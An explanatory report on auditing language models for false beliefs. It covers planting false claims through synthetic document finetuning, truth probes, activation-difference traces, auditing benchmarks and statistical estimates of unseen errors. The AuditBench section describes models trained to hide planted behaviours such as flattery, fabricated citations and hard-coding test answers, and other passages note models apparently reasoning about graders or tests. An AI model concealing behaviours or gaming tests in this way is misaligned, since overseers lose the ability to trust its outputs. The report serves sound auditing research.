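In 2024, users found that several language models answered that 9.11 was larger than 9.9. Transluce, a research organisation, investigated a version of this mistake, with 9.8 in place of 9.9, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It relied on descriptions of every neuron in Llama. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang et al., 2024) had produced these using another model. A neuron is a single unit of the network, so finding neurons takes no extra training, unlike finding a sparse autoencoder's features. Transluce's tool pointed to neurons that respond to dates and Bible verses, and suppressing such neurons could correct the answer. That makes sense, because 11 September comes after 8 September, and verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:8.

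A user commenting on *Introducing Transluce*, a letter from the organisation's founders, described a similar repair. Llama had said there were no r's in "berry". The tool showed active neurons related to currency and Indian cities, apparently because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. With those neurons suppressed, Llama correctly answered two. A single corrected answer is weak evidence that these neurons caused the error, since suppressing unrelated neurons might also have changed the answer.

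Neither mistake is clearly a false belief. A model may compare decimals correctly in a sum or a table and go wrong only when the question resembles one about dates. The numbers can also be ambiguous, because version 9.11 of a program comes after version 9.9. Judging by the neurons, one meaning of the symbols may have interfered with another, which would make this an error of retrieval.

The seahorse emoji is a better example of a false belief. A user's post on 6 September 2025 showed ChatGPT insisting that the emoji existed, but Unicode, the standard that defines emoji, had no seahorse. SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark* soon began testing other models for the same error. Theia Vogel found in *Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?* that GPT-5, Claude and others shared the belief, as do many people.

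Vogel examined the error with the logit lens, which applies a model's final step to activations from earlier layers to show which word the model would produce if it stopped there. According to an explanation quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, the model writes an emoji by building up activations that match the emoji's token. For a seahorse, it combines "seahorse" and "emoji", but no token matches the combination, so it outputs some other emoji. This helps explain why ChatGPT produced one wrong emoji after another.

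The logit lens explained the model's behaviour, but not why it believed the seahorse emoji existed. Vogel suggests that models may have learned the belief from people who wrote about the emoji as if it existed, or inferred it from the many other sea animals in Unicode. A proposal for a seahorse emoji was rejected in 2018.

An auditor could have found the seahorse error without a hypothesis and without looking inside the model. Unicode publishes a complete list of emoji, which can be used to check a model's answers, as the map of Manhattan was. Asking a model to list every animal emoji and comparing its list with Unicode's would probably have exposed the seahorse, along with any other animals the model had added.

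### Has a tool found one before people did?

No published case seems to show a tool that reads activations finding a naturally learned false belief before anyone noticed a symptom. The closest is probably Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Korean or another language. The verbalizer's descriptions mentioned the foreign language well before the model began to write in it. In the Russian case, they suggested that the model had decided the user's first language was Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed this to champagne.

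These descriptions led the researchers to faulty training data, in which the prompts had been translated into English but the replies had not. The model had apparently learned from this data the false rule that slight hints of a foreign background are a reason to switch languages. But the researchers already knew from the Russian replies that something was wrong.

Bazzani and Mossing report that, during the training of Claude Opus 4.8, researchers used descriptions to find cases where the model seemed to be thinking about a grader even though neither the prompt nor the output mentioned grading. Developers do grade models during training, so this unstated belief was probably correct.

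Descriptions sometimes also suggest that a model thinks it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such descriptions are more common in tests than in conversations with ordinary users. If one appears in an ordinary conversation, either the model has a false belief about its situation or the verbalizer's description is wrong. The researchers can compare rates across settings, but they can't verify an individual description because they have no independent record of what the model believed.

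## Have auditors found false beliefs that were planted in a model?

Auditors have found false beliefs that experimenters planted in a model, or at least worked out what they were about. Experimenters plant beliefs because nobody has a full list of a model's natural errors, so they can't score an auditing method by how many of those it finds. If they plant a false belief without telling the auditor what it is, they can check whether the auditor finds it. However, several of the methods that worked relied on side effects of the planting, which errors from ordinary training may not have.

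Planting false beliefs also helps with the identification problem, because it gives researchers examples of false statements that a model treats as true. This works only if the model comes to believe the statements and doesn't just learn to repeat them, so researchers have had to test for this.

### How to plant a false belief

The main method is synthetic document finetuning, which means training a model further on many generated documents that take a false claim for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to teach models that cakes should bake at 450°F (232°C) instead of the usual 350°F (177°C). The method has five steps:

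1. The researchers start with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true. It includes background, supporting reasons and consequences.
2. A language model lists types of document that could mention the claim, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It then proposes specific documents of each type and writes them.
3. The language model criticises and revises each document, for example to remove placeholders such as "[Name Here]".
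4. The researchers put the same short marker at the start of every document and mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
5. They train an existing chat model to predict the next token throughout this text, except for the marker itself. The model learns the claim but tends to bring it up unprompted only after the marker, which doesn't appear in ordinary conversations.

The documents average about 500 tokens, so 40,000 of them contain about 20 million. Generating them cost about $80 per false claim. Models' answers usually began to favor the claim after training on 2,000 to 10,000 documents.

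Documents worked better when they stated the claim directly and didn't contradict the original description. Whether they credited the claim to real institutions, fictional ones or none made little difference. More varied documents barely changed the model's answers to direct questions, but made the model much more likely to apply the claim elsewhere.

The researchers also began every document with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make a model believe something false. The warnings weakened only the most implausible beliefs. If ordinary training works the same way, a model could learn a false claim from satire or fiction even when the text is clearly labelled.

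### Four grades of plausibility

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. They sorted the claims into four levels by how much each conflicted with what the model had already learned.

| Grade | Example of a planted claim | Conflict with earlier training |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | None, because the training data end earlier |
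| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Contradicts some training text, but not basic knowledge |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Sounds plausible, but contradicts technical knowledge |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Contradicts basic science |

High scores for events after the cutoff are partly misleading. The researchers picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and planted claims that they hadn't happened. Llama often agreed with these claims even before the researchers planted them, because the false version was the more likely guess.

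### How deep does a planted belief go?

A model that answers "450°F" may only be repeating its training text. Slocum and colleagues therefore measured "belief depth", meaning whether the model uses the claim in related tasks, maintains it when challenged, and represents it internally in a similar way to genuine knowledge. They compared synthetic document finetuning with stating the claim in the prompt and with directly editing the model's parameters to replace one fact with another.

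To test the first criterion, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. None of these prompts included the right temperature for a cake, but a model that believed the false claim that cakes need a hotter oven should estimate higher maintenance costs, because hotter ovens wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers. Models that were finetuned or prompted to believe false claims used them in most cases, but did not use many of the egregious ones. Models that were edited directly mostly did not use the claims.

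Finetuned and prompted models differed on the second criterion. The researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the errors in a text that contained the false claim, and had Claude 4 Sonnet argue against the claim for four turns. Models with prompted beliefs often dropped the claim, while finetuned models mostly continued to assert all but the least plausible claims.

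Longer reasoning made little difference. In one example, Qwen3-32B noted that 350°F was common advice for cakes but still chose 450°F. Across the claims tested on that model, it changed its position partway through its reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

These tests help distinguish belief from role-play. When the researchers told an unmodified model to pretend a claim was true, it scored well on direct questions but much worse when they also told it to examine its own reasoning. An auditor who asked only direct questions could easily have mistaken the pretence for a belief.

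Some planted claims passed one test and failed another. A model trained on a false inverse cube law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The planted law doesn't meet this report's definition of a false belief, because the model didn't treat it as true across uses.

### What truth probes make of planted claims

For the third criterion, Slocum and colleagues trained ordinary truth probes on 200 true and false statements of general knowledge, then applied them to pairs of statements, each containing a planted claim and the truth it replaced. They counted the planting as successful only when a probe classified the planted claim as true and the original truth as false. By this measure, planting succeeded for most claims, but not for the most egregious ones. An auditor who trusted such a probe would have accepted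 the planted 450°F and flagged the correct 350°F as an error.

The probes gave similar readings for claims the researchers had only stated in the prompt, even though models often abandoned those claims when challenged. A high reading may therefore reflect only a momentary belief.

Slocum and colleagues then tried to build a probe that could pick out planted falsehoods. They planted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and also used 20 subjects on which they had planted nothing. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 subjects, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each subject. They call these adversarial probes because their training data includes planted claims labelled by whether they are true.

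The adversarial probes caught most of the planted falsehoods, but missed all the false events dated after the knowledge cutoff and three of the five dated before it. They classified planted true claims as true, so they weren't simply detecting that a claim had been planted.

The pattern may arise because the model had learned the true law of gravity in earlier training and still stored some of it, which the probe could detect, whereas it had never learned what really happened after its cutoff. Or the probe may have picked up a quirk of the documents. When the researchers analysed one of these probes with a sparse autoencoder, they found that it associated falsehood with hypothetical scenarios and truth with how normal a text seemed. The generated documents also used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web pages do. A probe that relied on such cues could identify a planted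 falsehood even if the model fully believed it.

Either explanation suggests that natural errors would be harder to find. If a model's training data contained only a wrong birthday for Adam Kalai, the model would have no true date stored, and the text would be unlikely to have presented the wrong one as surprising. That error is more like the planted events that the probes missed than like inverse cube gravity.

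### Asking the model what was planted

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether an auditor could find a planted claim by asking the model about it. They told the model that it had recently been trained on false information, asked it to identify that information, and counted as a success any reply that included something specific about the planted claim. A single question seldom worked, but longer conversations did better. In these, a second language model that hadn't been given the claim spent four turns helping the first try to identify it.

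These answers don't show that the model knew the claim was false. When the researchers told the model that its recent training had been on true information, it named the planted claim about as often. Slocum and colleagues conclude that planting a claim makes the model bring up its subject more readily. For example, after they planted a false account of how the US drug regulator approved Relyvrio, a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, the model could mention Relyvrio when asked about choosing a career in healthcare policy.

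The web pages and the marker were meant to reduce this effect. With both, the models could hardly ever identify the planted claim when asked a single question, though they still mentioned its subject somewhat more often than the original model did.

Asking a model instead whether it had any surprising or unconventional beliefs worked much better. It often named the planted one, probably because the documents had presented the claim as surprising, for instance as a discovery that overturned common practice. Slocum and colleagues treat this as a flaw in the documents and advise other researchers to remove it. The question is still easy to include in an audit, and it might turn up natural errors that people write about as surprising facts. But it would probably miss a wrong birthday, because the date wouldn't seem unusual.

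### Traces of recent training

An auditor can also compare a model's activations before and after finetuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) examined 33 models finetuned for narrow purposes. Researchers had made twenty of them by planting each of five false claims in four different models. The others included models trained on bad medical advice and one trained to love cats.

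The researchers ran 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text through each model and computed

d_j = average of (h_j after finetuning − h_j before finetuning)

where h_j is the list of activations at the model's middle layer for token j. They used only the first five tokens of each text. If finetuning had affected only how the model dealt with cakes, d_j should have been close to zero on unrelated text, or at least have had nothing to do with baking.

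They interpreted d_j in two ways. First, they converted it into the words it most resembled. For a small Gemma model with the cake belief, these words included "culinary" and "masterful". They also added a multiple of d_j to the model's activations while it answered an unrelated request. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the Gemma model began a text headed "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method".

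Next, Minder and colleagues gave these results to a GPT-5 auditor that hadn't been told what the finetuning was about. A second model graded the auditor's conclusions from 1 to 5. For planted beliefs, naming the right topic earned a 2, and higher grades required specific claims.

| What the auditor had | Grade 2 or above | Grade 4 or above |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to 20 ordinary prompts, plus 50 questions of its own | 39% | 1% |
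| Activation differences, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences, plus five questions | 91% | 30% |

These figures cover all 33 models, not just those with false beliefs. The auditor usually found the topic but often missed the details. Finding the topic still helps, because an auditor who knows to look at cake baking can ask about pans, ingredients and temperatures and check the answers against a cookbook.

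The traces seem to come from overfitting. Every document in the cake set is about baking, so a model can predict them better by shifting its predictions towards baking on any text. To test this, the researchers removed the part of the activations along d_j. All three models they tried got worse at predicting the finetuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

Mixing in ordinary text removes most of the trace. When Minder and colleagues used equal amounts of web text and planted documents, no auditor averaged more than a 2. But mixing also weakened the planted beliefs, especially in a small Llama model. Minder and colleagues also found that broad finetuning, the kind that turns a base model into a chatbot, leaves little or no readable trace.

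The method would be hard to use on natural errors even if they did leave traces, because it needs a copy of the model from before it learned the error. If the model learned the error in the first phase of training, such a copy exists only if the developer saved one partway through. Even then, the model would have learned a vast number of other things between any two saved versions.

### Auditors with more tools

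In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared auditing tools on a larger scale, but mostly for finding hidden behaviours rather than false beliefs. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, including flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and making up citations about AI safety. A model that makes up a citation doesn't necessarily hold a stable belief that the source exists.

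The researchers taught each of 14 behaviours in two ways, from example conversations and from synthetic documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, either by having them imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour or by using such answers as good examples and confessions as bad ones. They made one model for each behaviour and combination of training methods, 56 in total.

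The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and ended every investigation with ten guesses. An investigation succeeded if any guess described the planted behaviour.

| What the auditor had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a helper that wrote varied openings for the model to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a helper that got the model to write the user's side of conversations | 53.2% |
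| Chat, plus a helper that wrote the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus one of those three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus a change to the activations meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The helper was another language model that wrote many different prompts, ran them and gave the auditor all the results. Without the helper, the auditor often didn't use the techniques. In two-thirds of the investigations where plain-text continuation was available, the auditor never tried it.

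Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap, because a tool can produce good evidence without helping the auditor. In one case, a sparse autoencoder pointed to features about input and output formats in programming competitions. The model's hidden behaviour was to write programs that simply contained the expected test answers, but the auditor asked general questions about coding and missed it. The attempt to make models more honest led them to admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

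Tools that read activations helped only with some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained on documents and then taught to imitate unrevealing answers, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models trained with confessions as bad examples.

Plain-text continuation worked best on models trained on documents, succeeding 86.6% or 82.6% of the time, depending on how the researchers had discouraged confessions. This makes sense because a model recently trained on thousands of documents about its own behaviour may well produce another when continuing plain text. The technique helped much less with models trained on conversations. The hardest group was trained on conversations and given confessions as examples of what not to do. On these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

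The scoring also doesn't penalise wrong guesses. One right guess and nine wrong ones count as a success, although an auditor of real models would have to investigate all ten. The original Llama also had faults, which the researchers didn't remove. If an auditor correctly reports one of those but misses the planted behaviour, the investigation counts as a failure.

### A secret is not a false belief

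Many of these tools are designed to uncover information that a model hides. A common exercise uses models trained to give hints about a secret word, such as "leaf", without ever saying it. These models have the right answer but withhold it. In Minder and colleagues' tests, auditors with only chat access did very well on these models, whose replies openly acknowledged the guessing game.

A model might have learned that cakes bake at 350°F and still answer 450°F because its training rewarded that answer. An auditor can try to get the correct temperature by removing the incentive, writing the first words of the answer, or looking in the model's activations. If the model instead believes that cakes bake at 450°F, there is no hidden correct answer to find, and removing an incentive won't change what it says. It will state the false belief as soon as someone asks, so the difficulty for the auditor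 is knowing to ask about cakes.

Success at extracting secrets is therefore weak evidence that an auditor could find false beliefs. Techniques that make a model produce varied text could still help with both tasks, because they may bring up subjects the auditor hadn't considered. But to find false beliefs, the auditor would then have to check the model's claims against an outside record, whereas a confession to a secret shows the auditor what to look for.

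*Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) describes one way to tell whether a model believes a false claim or is only pretending to. Sutradhar and Roger used the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that estimates how activations at an earlier layer will affect the final layer. With it, they measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" showed up in a model's activations as it processed an answer based on a false claim.

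These words showed up clearly in the original model, Qwen3-8B, when the claim was only in the prompt. They hardly appeared in a model that had learned the same claim from synthetic documents, though they did appear when that model processed other false claims. An auditor could use this to find statements that a model makes without believing them, but a successfully planted belief looked like knowledge, as it did with the truth probes.

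### Planting thousands of beliefs at once

Synthetic document finetuning normally requires a separate training run for each claim, which limits how many beliefs researchers can test. Sutradhar and Roger trained a single model on documents about roughly 10,000 false claims and stated each document's claim in a special field of the prompt. They wanted the model to believe whatever claim appeared in that field, including claims it had never seen in training.

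A response counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim and didn't mention the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new claims, 9% of the original model's responses met this standard, compared with 65% after training on 100 claims and 86% after training on 10,000. The test claims came from the same generator as the training claims, and the rates were lower on two public datasets. The beliefs were also weaker than individually planted ones when a user pushed back.

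Sutradhar and Roger then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the claim without mentioning the prompt. This raised the scores, but they warn that it also makes them harder to trust, because the reward was very close to what the scores measure. The model may have learned to hide where the claim came from without believing it more.

The main purpose of this work is to test how models behave when they believe they are in a particular situation. Sutradhar and Roger's first attempts failed because their small models often already acted as if they believed ordinary prompts. The method could easily supply many planted beliefs for testing belief audits, but the experimenter would have to hide the prompt from the auditor.

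They also found that planting a single claim can damage other beliefs. Models with individually planted claims became much worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a made-up mineral called orrenite. The experimenter knows which claim was planted but may not know what other errors this caused. An auditor who reported one of those errors would be right, but a simple scoring rule would count the report as a false alarm.

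### Would the same methods find natural errors?

A method that finds planted beliefs may not work on natural errors, because it may depend on how recent, repeated or salient the planted beliefs are. A planted belief is usually among the last things a model learned, and it came from thousands of documents about one subject, whereas a natural error may come from a few sentences that appeared early in training, among text on many other subjects.

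Failures are more informative. If a truth probe classifies a planted false belief as knowledge, there is little reason to expect it to do better on a natural false belief that the model holds just as firmly. Natural errors may sometimes be easier to find, though. Tens of thousands of documents that all give 450°F leave the model with little conflicting evidence about the planted claim, whereas natural training text often contains both an error and its correction. In the natural case, the model's answers might vary enough for an uncertainty measure to detect the error.

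Experimenters could make planted errors more like natural ones by scattering a few false statements through a much larger and more varied training set. Alber and colleagues' medical experiment was closer to this, but the researchers didn't ask an auditor to find the false claims without being told what they were.

Experimenters could also plant true claims the same way they plant false ones, as Slocum and colleagues did for their adversarial probes. If an auditor flagged the true claims just as often, the method would be detecting recent training rather than error. None of the tests described here that used an investigating auditor included this comparison for false beliefs.

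## How can an auditor tell an error from a discovery, and estimate what was missed?

When researchers plant a false belief in a model, they know what an auditor should find. Nobody knows this for a model's natural errors, so the auditor has to work out what an unexpected finding is. It may be a false belief the model holds, a pattern that the auditor's method produced and the model never learned, or something true that the model learned and people hadn't noticed. Even then, the auditor won't know how many errors the audit missed. Statistical methods can estimate that number, but only for errors the audit could have found.

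### Findings from a model that has learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the fish's brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis made so many comparisons that some came out positive by chance, and it didn't correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that methods for examining language models have a similar problem. Other researchers have found that sparse autoencoders produce sensible-looking features even from models with random parameters. Such a model has learned nothing, so anything that looks like a belief in it must come from the method or the input.

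The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on many untrained copies of a model. If B is the number of copies, then

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (B + 1)

A low p means that random models rarely do as well as the trained one. With 100 random models, the lowest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01.

The researchers tried this on three kinds of probe. The first read from BERT, an early language model, whether a film review was positive or negative. It beat guessing at every layer, but it didn't do significantly better than probes on 100 untrained copies of BERT at any layer. The second labelled words with parts of speech, and it beat the probes on untrained copies only in BERT's middle layers. The other layers may still hold the information, because much of it is already in the lists of numbers that represent each token at the start,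 and it survives a pass through random layers.

The third probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using a small Pythia model. The researchers kept the model's learned token embeddings and randomised only the layers after them. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, which fell to about 0.38 by the end of the random layers. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and in the last few layers the difference was far too large to be chance. So the model had learned something about geography beyond what its token embeddings carry, but a good part of the probe's success came from those embeddings. If a probe like this placed Prague east of Vienna, the auditor would need to check whether the mistake came from the trained layers or from the tokens in the names.

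An untrained copy of Pythia would provide a similar check on Dunn and Eida's invented splits.

An untrained model is not a useful baseline for behavioural queries because it outputs only random tokens. An auditor can instead use controls such as asking about invented entities or working out what random answers would score.

If an auditor tests 1,000 candidate beliefs and accepts any with p below 0.05, about 50 will pass by chance. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by 1,000, but reaching a p of 0.00005 would take at least 19,999 untrained copies. If the auditor instead uses the first search only to pick the ten best candidates, then tests those on new data, the threshold is 0.005, which takes 199 copies. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work from its rules, because exploration is meant to find hypotheses rather than test them.

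Beating an untrained model is a weak test. A more serious problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence. In its example, a network copies a yes-or-no input to two units, A and B, and answers yes if either is on. A researcher who switches off B finds that A alone gives the right answers, and could conclude that A is responsible for them. Another researcher could switch off A and conclude the same about B. Forcing each unit on and off while the other keeps running would show that there are two routes to the answer. An auditor who finds one internal cause of a false answer may similarly have found only one of several.

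### New chess ideas from AlphaZero

A finding that survives these checks could still be true. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-documented search for knowledge that a machine has and people lack. AlphaZero is a program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself, without training on human games.

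The researchers looked for concepts, which they represented as directions in AlphaZero's activations. They began with positions where two versions of the program, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring many possible continuations. For each position, the researchers compared the continuation it chose with worse ones it had considered, and looked for a list of weights v such that

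v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the chosen and the worse continuation. Among all the lists that meet this condition, they took the one whose weights had the smallest total size, which leaves most of them at zero. Nobody had to name a concept in advance.

This produced many candidates, so the researchers applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final one on fewer than 20% of the concept's example positions, trained it on some examples, and tested it on others. They then compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested for novelty, keeping a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct v better than patterns from grandmasters' games could. It removed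 27.1% of the rest, so 17 or 18 out of 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving concepts. They studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 51 afterwards. Each improved by 6 to 42 percentage points. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts tested, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

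In one puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The weakness made it possible to sacrifice the queen later for lasting pressure. One of the players called another of AlphaZero's ideas "not natural".

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that their study is only a proof of concept. They report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But the results were eight gains, three ties and two losses, all in whole puzzles. By the usual formula, the standard error should be at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than the paper suggests. The study also had no comparison in which grandmasters studied random positions, so they may have improved simply by learning to look for strange moves.

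A more basic limitation for an auditor is that a solution counted as "correct" if it matched AlphaZero's own move. That standard is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero has shown its strength by winning games, but not for a language model's beliefs about medicine or history. The two filters select concepts that are new and teachable, but a false belief can be both. Slocum and colleagues had little trouble teaching models the false belief that cakes should be baked at 450°F. An auditor therefore needs evidence that an unexpected belief is true before calling it a discovery.

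### Records, experts and experiments

For most factual claims, that evidence is a record, such as a register of births or Unicode's list of emoji. Records are easy to consult, but they have gaps and mistakes. Suppose a record is wrong about 1% of entries and a model is wrong about 10%, independently of each other. Leaving aside cases where both are wrong, the record will be wrong in about 8% of their disagreements. If the model's error rate falls to 2%, that share rises to about a third, so apparent errors are more often worth rechecking as a model improves.

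Where there is no record, an auditor can ask experts. For a grammatical pattern, the experts should include people who use the dialects and registers in which it might be correct. The experts shouldn't know which claims came from the model. The auditor should also mix in claims known to be true or false, to measure how often the experts are wrong.

Experiments are slower but don't depend on anyone's prior opinion, so they are the best test of a possible discovery. An auditor who doubts that cakes bake at 450°F can bake one at that temperature and another at the usual one. An auditor can also check whether a software package exists by trying to install it, which takes seconds. Many claims can't be tested by experiment, though. If the only record of someone's birthday is lost, the auditor has to leave the question open.

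### Why another language model is a weak judge

Checking thousands of claims by hand is slow, so auditors often give the job to a second language model. This works badly if the two models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models share mistakes, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards, one covering 71 models and the other 349.

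On the smaller leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the larger one, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

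In an audit, a judge will therefore pass many errors as correct. Suppose a model gets 200 out of 1,000 questions wrong, and the judge is also wrong on 100 of those. If the judge gives the same wrong answer to 60 of them, it will accept 60 errors, or 30% of the model's errors. If it is also wrong on 20 questions that the model got right, it will reject 20 correct answers. The model's accuracy will then appear to be 84% instead of 80%. Kim and colleagues found this inflation whenever the judge was more accurate than the model it judged. A less accurate judge made the model look worse than it was by rejecting correct answers to questions it got wrong itself, so it would probably reject a real discovery too.

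Tan and colleagues found that a second model seldom repeated the first one's self-consistent errors. This doesn't contradict Kim and colleagues' result, because Tan and colleagues also counted questions that the second model got right, while Kim and colleagues counted only questions that both models got wrong.

Polling many models doesn't solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but an auditor couldn't tell from the vote which one was right.

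Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys. If a key is wrong, good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong, which might also be part of why accurate models agree more. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed the same 160 questions out of more than 12,000. All 37 gave the same answer to one question, and 36 gave the same answer to each of six others. Those seven results could reflect shared misconceptions or errors in the key, and a person would have to check a textbook to find out which. An auditor can use agreement among models to decide which questions to check first.

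### No errors in 1,000 checks

Once an auditor can recognise errors, the next task is to estimate how many remain. In the simplest case, the auditor checks 1,000 beliefs at random and finds no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero. If it is r, the chance of finding no errors in n checks is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

(1 − r)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so r ≈ 0.003

If an auditor checks 1,000 randomly chosen beliefs and finds no errors, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.3% of the model's beliefs are false. The limit is close to 3/n for n checks without an error, so showing that fewer than one belief in a million is false would take about three million such checks.

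Even an error rate of 0.3% would mean about 115,000 false entries in a database the size of GPTKB 2.0, which has 38.4 million triples. The 0.3% limit assumes that the judge catches every error. If the judge misses 30% of them, as in the example above, the limit rises to 0.3%/0.7, or about 0.43%.

### How many kinds of error are still unseen?

An auditor who does find errors can group them into kinds, such as wrong dates for art exhibitions or extra prizes for politicians. Suppose a random sample contains 100 errors of 60 kinds:

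| Times the kind appeared | Number of kinds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 45 |
| 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 |
| 5, 6, 8 and 11 | 1 each |

The chance that the next error will be of a new kind is about 45%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The auditor can see why it works by setting aside each of the 100 errors in turn and checking whether the other 99 include one of the same kind. For 45 of the errors, they don't, so 45% would have been of a new kind if found last.

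The estimate doesn't tell the auditor how many kinds are missing. The 45% could be spread over 50 unseen kinds or 50,000. The estimate also depends on how finely the auditor divides the errors. If "wrong date" counts as a single kind, few kinds will appear only once, and the search will seem nearly complete.

A related formula predicts how many new kinds a longer search would find. If n₁ kinds appeared once, n₂ twice and so on, then a further search t times as long should find

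t·n₁ − t²·n₂ + t³·n₃ − …

With another 100 errors (t = 1), the estimate is 45 − 8 + 3, plus four terms that cancel out, or 40 new kinds. With another 200 errors (t = 2), the estimate is 1,842, which is impossible because 200 errors can't belong to more than 200 kinds. Raising t to large powers gives enormous weight to the single kind that appeared 11 times.

Statisticians fix this by shrinking the later terms. The smoothed version multiplies the term for nₛ by the probability of at least s successes in k trials, each with a 1/(t + 1) chance of success. With k = 6, the predicted number of new kinds in another 200 errors falls to about 70.

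These estimates assume random sampling. Stochastic error ascent, for instance, selects text that resembles the errors it has already found, so it would turn up the same kinds repeatedly and the estimate of the unseen share would be too low.

### Counting theorems that a model hasn't mentioned

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) applied the smoothed formula to language models in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*. They asked nine models to list mathematical theorems, 20 at a time, in 30,000 separate requests. They looked up each name in Wikipedia and two mathematical databases, discarded the ones they couldn't verify, and merged different names for the same theorem. They then estimated how many more theorems each model would name in 100 times as many requests.

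GPT-4o named 702 theorems and GPT-3.5 named 868. But more of GPT-4o's theorems were rare in its answers, so the formula gave it a higher estimated total, 1,189 compared with 1,064 for GPT-3.5. In the same test on human diseases, a Llama model named 1,777 and had an estimated total of 7,564.

To check the method, Li and colleagues hid part of each model's answers and predicted how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were very accurate. However, the hidden part was at most three times as large as the visible part, so the test doesn't show that the method works when it extrapolates by a factor of 100. The results also depended on the prompt, with clearer instructions and longer lists raising both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total.

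Because the researchers discarded names they couldn't verify, they estimated the number of unseen true answers rather than unseen errors. An auditor could instead keep only the false answers and estimate how many more there are. But a model that guesses can invent a new theorem every time, and each invention would appear only once and raise the estimate, so the auditor would first have to separate the false beliefs from the guesses.

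### Comparing two auditors

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same method, called capture–recapture, works with two auditors. Suppose one finds 40 errors and the other finds 30, and six errors are on both lists. The second auditor found 6 of the first one's 40, or 15%. If the second auditor also found 15% of all the errors, there are 30/0.15 = 200. In general,

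total = (first auditor's errors × second auditor's errors) / errors found by both

The two lists contain 64 different errors, so about 136 remain. This figure is rough because it depends on a very small overlap. An overlap of four would have given an estimated total of 300, and nine would have given 133.

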